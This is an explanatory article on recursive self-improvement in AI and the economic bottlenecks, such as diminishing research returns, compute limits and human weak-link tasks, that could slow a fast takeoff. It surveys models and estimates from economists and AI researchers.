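# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the bottlenecks that could slow a fast takeoff

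## What are recursive self-improvement and a fast takeoff?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their own successors. A fast takeoff, or intelligence explosion, is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. RSI does not guarantee a fast takeoff, because AI systems could help build their successors for decades while progress stayed steady or even slowed.

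Both ideas date from the 1960s, when the most advanced programs played draughts and proved elementary theorems. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

### How the loop works

After a company trains a language model, its researchers can put copies of it to work on the next one. Running a finished model uses inference compute, so a company with 10,000 copies working as programmers needs enough inference compute to run them all.

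The copies write and debug the software that will train the next model. With more or less human guidance, they also propose changes to the training method and test them on small models, which uses experimental compute. A typical experiment trains forty small networks to find out which of two ideas works better. The next model's training uses the changes that pass these tests, along with data generated by the current model. The company then uses training compute to produce the model it will release, for instance in a run that occupies a whole data centre for three months. If the new model writes better code and designs better experiments than the old one, the next round starts with more capable AI researchers.

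AI systems have been taking single steps of this kind for a decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) mentions systems that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022.

Researchers measure improvement in methods as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year.

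Capability is harder to measure, and the two common measures both have flaws. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is the length of tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so that a model strong in mathematics and another strong in coding can be compared on the same scale.

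The loop could become powerful because better software makes each AI researcher more capable and lets the same chips run more of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do research at expert level, with running costs like today's, one leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes expert-level AI and does not cover how much a million researchers could get done with a fixed supply of chips for their experiments.

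### Good's argument and the step it left out

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later authors usually date to 1965. The essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

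A few years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had sketched how people might get there. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. By "explosive" development he meant development far faster than any science had ever seen, which is close to the modern idea of compressing years of progress into months. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely. An associate editor of the book cautioned that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a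 very long time to make progress on them.

Good's premises do not show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability, the successor designs a machine that scores 5 points higher still, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever scores 20 points above the first. An explosion requires a further premise about how much each gain in ability increases the capacity to make the next. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in 2010, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of sixty years of terminology.

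J. S. Hall argues that even if people could, given enough time, build a machine equal to a human mind, it would not follow that either the people or the machine could keep improving themselves without limit. Cunningham and colleagues argue in economic terms that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input delays the self-improvement loop.

The name "recursive self-improvement" came later. Ord credits it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001; Cunningham and colleagues are less sure of its origin but agree that Yudkowsky popularised it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, included a section on "seed AI", which he later defined as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He returned to the subject in a blog post of 1 December 2008. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a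 later forum thread on the post, he argued that when a process that is good at developing other processes is applied to itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden leap in capability. Yudkowsky thus allowed for failure, which Good had ruled out with the word "unquestionably", but he thought progress at anything like a human pace very unlikely.

A seed AI would rewrite its own program, whereas today's systems mostly help to build new ones. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes the two cases. In "easy" RSI, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. In "hard" RSI, a system changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. The loop described above needs only easy RSI.

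### Five things that go by one name

In a note for METR, economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill compared how people currently use the term "recursive self-improvement". Everyone they cite means some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In his newsletter in June 2026, however, Clark described both this "maximalist" version and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. Cunningham and Whitfill gave up using the term in a technical sense. Ord still uses it and applies it as widely as possible, even to cases where people do almost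 all the work.

Feedback by itself is ordinary. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips, and the computer industry has had this loop for decades without an intelligence explosion. If RSI means any feedback, it is certainly happening, but that definition doesn't help predict how fast AI will progress.

Full automation of AI research concerns who does the work, and its definitions also set different thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost, though a company might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. The analyst Ajeya Cotra distinguishes three milestones. At "adequacy", AI systems could barely keep the research going without any humans. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing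 the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise productivity. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden set a far higher threshold, requiring AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the thinking for every person replaced, so their definition already includes a large jump in research effort. Results derived from one of these thresholds do not carry over to another.

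A one-off speed-up raises the pace of progress, but the pace does not keep rising afterwards. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code and run faster, but a second pass gains little or nothing. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level programs that run on AI chips reach 50 per cent of their possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. A large enough one-off gain could still amount to a fast takeoff for a while, since a company working twelve times as fast would make a year's progress in a month.

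Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Economists define it precisely using elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. If one per cent more experimental compute brings 0.4 per cent more algorithmic improvement per month, the elasticity is 0.4. Algorithmic efficiency meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration if a one per cent rise in efficiency increases the amount of new improvement per month by more than one per cent, counting every way that higher efficiency feeds back into research. The growth rate then rises as efficiency rises. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, because automated researchers may find each further improvement harder than the last. Even an acceleration that meets the condition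 can later stop, because the elasticities can fall as the process goes on.

Growth to infinity in finite time is a narrower mathematical idea. If the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, and capability reaches infinity at that date. If the nth doubling instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), progress still speeds up forever, but the total time grows without limit, so capability remains finite on every date. In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones called growth that accelerates without bound but stays finite a "Type I" explosion, and growth that reaches infinity in finite time a "Type II" explosion. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A model that reaches infinity can still describe a long period of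 rapid growth before some limit it omits takes effect.

Like RSI, "intelligence explosion" has no settled definition. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of advances compressed into months or less, a far weaker claim. "Takeoff" can also be defined economically. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. By that test, AI capabilities could advance rapidly inside a company for some time before anyone could call the takeoff fast, because factories, hospitals and building sites would have to change too.

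### The software loop and the hardware loop

AI can speed up its own development through software (data, algorithms, code and the way a company organises its research) or hardware (the quality and number of chips). Some early mathematical models described this feedback loop in hardware. Ord cites Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000, who imagined AI labour speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

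Recent work concentrates on software, largely because software improvements can be used sooner than hardware improvements. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost as soon as training ends. An improved chip design has to be manufactured first, and more chips may require new plants and data centres, which take years to build. Researchers are therefore interested in a software-driven takeoff, in which AI systems find ways to run more and better AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Each cycle of this process still takes some minimum time. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time, and a training run of several months is a large part of it.

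Cunningham and colleagues also model a slower feedback loop that runs through revenue. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. This already happens at individual firms. The revenue loop can operate alongside the software loop, and could in principle supply the computing power or data that the software loop runs short of.

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow the software loop. First, returns diminish as easy improvements run out and additional researchers duplicate each other's efforts. Second, research depends on compute for experiments and data for training, which may not grow fast enough. Third, some tasks may prove hard to automate. Fourth, some processes take time, especially long training runs.

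## When does AI progress outrun diminishing returns?

As the easy improvements run out, each new improvement takes more research, but each one also adds to the supply of AI researchers. Progress speeds up if that supply grows faster than the amount of research each improvement takes.

Economists compare AI progress with diminishing returns using the return to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when r is above one and fades when r is below one. Most published estimates for AI software are above one, but they rest on little data and describe research that people did.

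### The Jones model of research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a simple equation for how research improves technology. Jones wrote it for the productivity of a whole economy, and others have since used it for single technologies such as computer hardware and medicines. For AI, the equation is

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponents λ and β describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

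λ measures how much faster a larger workforce makes progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure these exponents, cite a 2020 analysis by Sequeira and Neves that pooled earlier studies and found fairly strong losses of this kind.

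β measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once efficiency has doubled, and if β is 2, they achieve a quarter.

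Suppose a company wants efficiency to keep growing at a constant rate. When efficiency doubles, A^β rises by a factor of 2^β, so E^λ must rise by the same factor, which takes β/λ doublings of effort. Each doubling of effort therefore yields λ/β doublings of efficiency, and this ratio is r. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, r is 0.5, and the company must quadruple its research effort for every doubling of efficiency. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so r is the same whichever is used.

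As long as people do the research, the number of researchers depends on hiring. Progress can stay steady at any positive r if companies hire fast enough, but with a fixed staff it slows whenever β is above zero.

### What full automation changes

Once AI systems do the research, the size of the workforce depends on how efficiently they run. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a hypothetical example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

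If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the pair finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Progress stays steady if the number exactly doubles each time, which corresponds to r = 1.

In the Jones equation, automation makes E depend on A. Halving the compute needed to run a model doubles the number of AI researchers. Halving the compute needed to train a model makes each researcher more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that this gain is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. In both cases research effort is proportional to efficiency, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with efficiency if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above one.

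Acceleration is self-sustaining only if a one per cent rise in efficiency raises the amount of new improvement per month by more than one per cent. The increase is 1 − β + λ per cent, so λ must be larger than β. The λ comes from the extra AI labour. Without it, the increase is 1 − β per cent, which Cunningham and colleagues note is below one in studies of AI and other software. A fixed human workforce would therefore not produce self-sustaining acceleration on its own.

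If λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months, the length of later doublings depends on r. At r = 1.5, β is two-thirds and each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before, so the next two take about 4.8 and 3.8 months. At r = 1, every doubling takes six months. At r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and the next two doublings take about 7.1 and 8.5 months. Five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 20 months at r = 1.5, 30 months at r = 1 and 44 months at r = 0.8. Over a few doublings, an r slightly above one gives much the same result as an r slightly below it, and the difference becomes extreme only if r keeps its value for a long time.

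Duplicated effort weakens the acceleration even when r stays the same. At r = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, if the first doubling takes six months, the next two take about 5.3 and 4.8 months. Progress still accelerates, but half as strongly on a logarithmic scale as it would without duplication. The calculation also assumes that AI systems do every research task. While people still do some of the tasks, doubling AI labour less than doubles research effort.

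### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 0.27. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assembled these data for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and arrived at 0.32 with a slightly different method. They also found that steady progress took more and more research effort in every industry they studied, from agriculture to semiconductors.

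That finding shows that β is above zero, but r can still be above one, so it does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Computer hardware is the clearest case. Engineers needed ever more research to keep improving chips, yet Davidson estimated in earlier work that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, and about five times for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. Eth and Davidson warn that these figures may be somewhat too high. The figures also measure the return to spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, so the return to labour alone would be lower.

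To estimate r for software, Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Later versions play as well as earlier ones with less computation, so the frequent updates provide a detailed record of how efficiency changed. The researchers fitted a version of the Jones model that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks. Their central estimate was about 0.83.

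Eth and Davidson collected further estimates by Epoch AI, most of them for fields closer to modern AI. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most recent set. Ho and Whitfill counted papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They then compared the growth in papers with published estimates of how fast training efficiency had improved. Their central estimates of r ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

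| Field | Central estimate of r | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 0.25 to 0.32 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | Eth and Davidson |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90 per cent range 0.8 to 2.4) | Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | Eth and Davidson |
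| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.9 (90 per cent range 1.1 to 3.2) | Ho and Whitfill |

Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent range lies wholly above one only for language models. The ranges for their other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so the data are compatible with progress that accelerates strongly or fades quickly. Chess has the best record of efficiency over time, and its central estimate is below one, but chess is further from the work of an AI company than language models are.

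Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. They used data from OpenAI, whose spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025 and whose staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. Over a similar period, the training efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort because they estimated that it took up 59 to 75 per cent of the research budget. If labour has the remaining third, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. Using one company's staff and compute instead of paper counts therefore lowers the estimate for language models from almost two to just under one.

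Eth and Davidson argue that the estimates from training efficiency leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning models or giving them better tools. These gains multiply with gains in training. If the same research effort doubles both, overall efficiency rises fourfold, which is two doublings instead of one. Eth and Davidson think this could as much as double r, and that new capabilities which efficiency figures miss could plausibly double it again. Their best guess for r is therefore about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

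### Problems with the estimates

The Jones equation has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), and Erdil and colleagues show that estimating them takes at least four measurements of efficiency over time. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field of AI, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the available data. With so little data, the starting range considerably affects the answer.

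Even many years of data may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues had 67 years of US figures, but research effort and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years are worth only about three independent observations for this purpose. They could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The ratio r is easier to estimate than either exponent, and if λ is positive, they put it at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

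The same difficulty appears in the AI estimates. Chan and colleagues report that the central values, averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if extra researchers never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic but hope that the ratio of λ to β is still sound. But any forecast of how quickly progress would accelerate depends on the difference between the two exponents, so it needs each value separately.

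Research effort is hard to measure even when the statistics are good. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they did not know how to add up the work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs behind it. AI has the same problem. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique called residual connections that owes much to computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. The estimate of r can depend heavily on whose work is counted. If efficiency and the number of specialists in a field both double every year, r is one, but if the wider group whose work contributes doubles only every two years, counting that group instead makes r two. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise the estimates based on AI companies, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more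 slowly.

It is also unclear how much additional research a gain in efficiency produces. The threshold is one only if doubling efficiency doubles the effective number of researchers. If it raises that number by just 50 per cent, the equation gives a threshold of about 1.7, which only the estimates for language models and logic solvers in the table exceed. The threshold could also be lower than one. Chan and colleagues point out that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so a more capable model could contribute far more than a larger number of copies. Nearly all the AI estimates use training efficiency, where this uncertainty is greatest. Gains in inference efficiency directly increase the number of copies a company can run, but nobody knows whether r is the same for inference efficiency.

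Researchers' compute also grew rapidly over the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments, or from methods that help much only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Eth and Davidson add that each increase in scale may have given researchers new easy improvements to find, which would stop appearing if the stock of chips stopped growing. Both effects make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips. The size of the correction depends on how well AI labour can replace compute, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure. On one simple assumption about how well it can, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below one.

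Even a perfectly measured value of r for human research might not hold after automation. Economists developed the Jones model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply research effort many times over within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can add. Ho and Whitfill consider this version more realistic but harder to estimate.

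The value of r will also change as AI improves. It must reach zero at the physical limits of what software can do on a given set of chips, and it could fall below one long before that. Eth and Davidson argue that if full automation arrives sooner, r will have fallen less by then, which makes acceleration more likely. They see no reason to expect the first AI systems that can do all the research to be close to the limits. But even if much room for improvement remains, the next improvements could still be hard to find.

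Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to replace some of these guesses with measurements. For example, an experiment could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how budget size affects the number of improvements they find. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that such experiments can settle the question. Before full automation, experiments can only study AI systems that need people for part of the work. The post argues that these systems will run into diminishing returns even if later systems that can do all of the work would not.

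## Why can one slow task hold back a largely automated process?

If AI systems do 90 per cent of the work in AI research and people do the other 10 per cent, the human work limits how fast the whole process can go, however fast the AI systems become. The limit depends on how far researchers can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. If they cannot do this at all, automating 90 per cent of the work makes research at most ten times as productive, but if they can do it to a moderate degree, the limit could be several hundred times.

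### Amdahl's law

The simplest version of this limit is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967 for machines that split a calculation among many processors. Some steps have to run one after another, so extra processors cannot shorten them.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work instant. The other 10 days remain, so the project goes ten times as fast. If AI makes 99 days of the work instant, the project takes one day, which is a hundred times as fast. In general, if a share α of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − α) + α/s) times as fast. When α is 0.9, a tenfold speed-up of the automated work makes the project 5.3 times as fast, a hundredfold speed-up makes it 9.2 times as fast, and no speed-up can make it more than ten times as fast.

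The share α is a share of the time that research took before automation, so a company whose AI systems write all its code may have automated much less than 90 per cent of its research. If programming took up 30 per cent of its researchers' time, making it instant would make research only 1.4 times as fast. Research time also includes waiting. If a year-long project includes a three-month training run that nobody can shorten, automating everything else makes the project at most four times as fast.

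### A formula for partly automated research

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice, researchers can substitute some of one kind for another. If they have little time to decide which experiment to run next, they can ask AI systems to analyze the last one more thoroughly, so that they need to do less thinking themselves.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is close to zero, research requires its tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. When σ is between zero and one, the tasks are complements. More of one partly makes up for less of another, but even an unlimited amount of one cannot fully replace another.

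Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses this idea to calculate the output of a research process that is partly automated:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research output, L is the number of human researchers, X is AI labour in human-researcher equivalents, and α is the share of tasks that AI systems can do. The formula assumes that the company divides people and AI systems among the tasks in the most productive way, which usually means that people do only the tasks AI cannot. If AI labour is so scarce that each automated task would get less work than each task left to people, people also help with the automated tasks, and output is L + X.

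For a company with L = 1 (one unit could stand for its whole research staff), α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to R = 1/(0.81/X + 0.01). With AI labour of 10, output is about 11 times what the staff could produce alone. With AI labour of 1,000 it is about 93 times, and with 1,000,000 about 100 times. The last thousandfold increase in AI labour adds only about 8 per cent to output. Automating more tasks would help far more. With AI labour at 1,000, raising the automated share from 90 to 99 per cent increases output from about 93 times what the staff could produce alone to about 926 times.

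As X grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, because X has a negative exponent. Output then approaches a ceiling of

L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The ceiling depends heavily on σ. The table gives it as a multiple of what the human staff could produce without AI.

| σ | 90 per cent automated, people stay at their old tasks | 90 per cent automated, people move to the remaining tasks | 99 per cent automated, people move to the remaining tasks |
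|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 370 | 134,000 |

Much of the gain from automation comes from moving people to the tasks that remain. When AI systems take over nine tasks in ten, the staff can concentrate on the tenth, which then gets ten times as much labour. Without this reassignment, the ceiling would be ten times lower at every value of σ, and automation would bring no gain if the tasks had to be done in fixed proportions. Amdahl's law gives the same result as the formula with σ near zero because it assumes that researchers spend the 90 days they save on further projects.

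A company with little AI labour gains little from a high ceiling. Output can never exceed L + X, so AI labour of 10 raises output to at most 11, even if the ceiling is 370. Tadepalli's formula also covers only labour and leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could limit output too.

How much a tenfold rise in research output speeds up progress depends on λ, the Jones equation's exponent for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, progress is at first ten times as fast, and the company makes a year's progress in about five weeks. If λ is 0.5, progress is about 3.2 times as fast, and a year's progress takes nearly four months. Even the lowest ceiling for 90 per cent automation could therefore allow a large one-off speed-up.

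### Weak links in the economy

Economists reached the same idea by studying whole economies. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones grow. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) lists agriculture and manufacturing among the fast industries and many services among the slow ones. When food becomes cheaper, people buy only a little more of it and spend most of the savings on other things. A growing share of spending then goes to work whose productivity rises slowly, which holds back growth in the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

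Aghion and colleagues applied Baumol's idea to automation, including the automation of research. In their model, tasks are complements and the scarcest ones limit output, which they call a "weak link" production function. Machines already do some research tasks, such as sequencing genomes and much of data analysis. If machines take over a few more and automation then stops, researchers become more productive by a fixed factor. But as long as new ideas keep getting harder to find, the economy's long-run growth rate stays the same. As machines become plentiful, the number of researchers limits the output of ideas.

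They also found that automating a task concentrates people on fewer tasks, which raises output, but spreads the existing machines over more tasks, which lowers it. Automating another task raises output overall only if there is more machine capacity per automated task than labour per human task. The same condition determines when people in Tadepalli's model go back to helping with automated tasks.

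The preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much US output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy. Infinitely productive software would raise total output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3. The paper estimates that work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in all of that work would raise output by half if σ is 0.5, and by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3. The calculation understates the eventual gain because it leaves everyone else's work unchanged and does not count what displaced workers could produce in other jobs.

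Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, citing a 2022 analysis that pooled many estimates of how easily capital can replace labour and found the same average. Two other studies they cite, from 2021 and 2025, give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all these figures as upper limits on σ because the estimates also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also point out that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen as they became cheaper.

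In another calculation, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines kept improving at their historical rate but firms automated no new tasks after 1950. US businesses would then have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. This estimate assumes that σ is 0.3, and the loss falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1. It also relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms had automated in each period. The calculation estimates how much weak links would limit growth under those assumptions, but it is not evidence that σ is low.

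In AI research, the weak links might be tasks that require judgement. Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Cunningham and colleagues similarly mention a lack of "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, as a reason AI might help with only some parts of research.

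Economy-wide figures don't measure how easily AI analysis can replace human judgement inside an AI company. Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and he considers a range of 0 to 0.83. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, that range implies a ceiling between 10 and about 760,000 times the output of the human staff. Because the tasks are complementary, there is some ceiling, but on present evidence it could be too high to matter for a long time.

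### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher François Chollet included bottlenecks in a broader argument against fast takeoff in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". According to passages quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet concluded that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions prevent self-improving systems from making exponential progress in practice, and that such systems tend to improve at a steady rate or level off. He saw human civilisation as one such system, already improving itself at a roughly linear pace.

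In the podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving. He argues that self-improvement rarely leads to an explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he adds that progress looks roughly linear in every field he knows. Crivello disagrees, arguing that civilisation's progress has already been exponential.

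Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is consistent with Amdahl's law if AI improves only one part of research, but it is weaker if AI improves most parts at once, because the remaining bottleneck may still allow a very large speed-up. The history of science is also hard to interpret, because whether progress looks linear depends on how one measures it, and diminishing returns could slow science even without bottlenecks. Scientists have also never had machines that could do most of their thinking, so the record mainly covers research in which people did that part themselves.

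Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He aimed to test Chollet's arguments, not to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Chollet had argued that intelligence is always part of a broader system, so nobody can make a mind arbitrarily capable independently of its situation. People, he said, need human culture to develop their intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that no major technical writer on the subject had claimed otherwise, and that a mind can still work well in a very wide range of situations. He pointed out that human intelligence works on the Moon, although evolution never prepared people for it.

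He also gave the example of the board game Go, whose masters learn from other players and a large record of past games. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, first learned from such a record. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and within three days it played far better than any human.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a new method can remove the need for an input people had relied on for centuries. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could measure its own progress without human help. Much of AI research has no test as quick and reliable. A company may need a long training run to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and people may disagree about whether a research direction is promising.

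### How a company could raise the ceiling

The simplest way to ease a human bottleneck is to move more people to it. The formula already includes this gain, but it assumes that everyone can do the remaining work equally well. A programmer replaced by AI may be poor at choosing research directions. If none of the displaced staff could do the remaining tasks, the ceiling with σ at 0.5 and 90 per cent automation would fall from 100 to 10.

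A company could also make people better at the tasks they keep. The ceiling is proportional to L, so tools that double people's productivity at those tasks double the ceiling, whatever the value of σ. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that either a machine or a person does each task, when people often work with AI on the same task.

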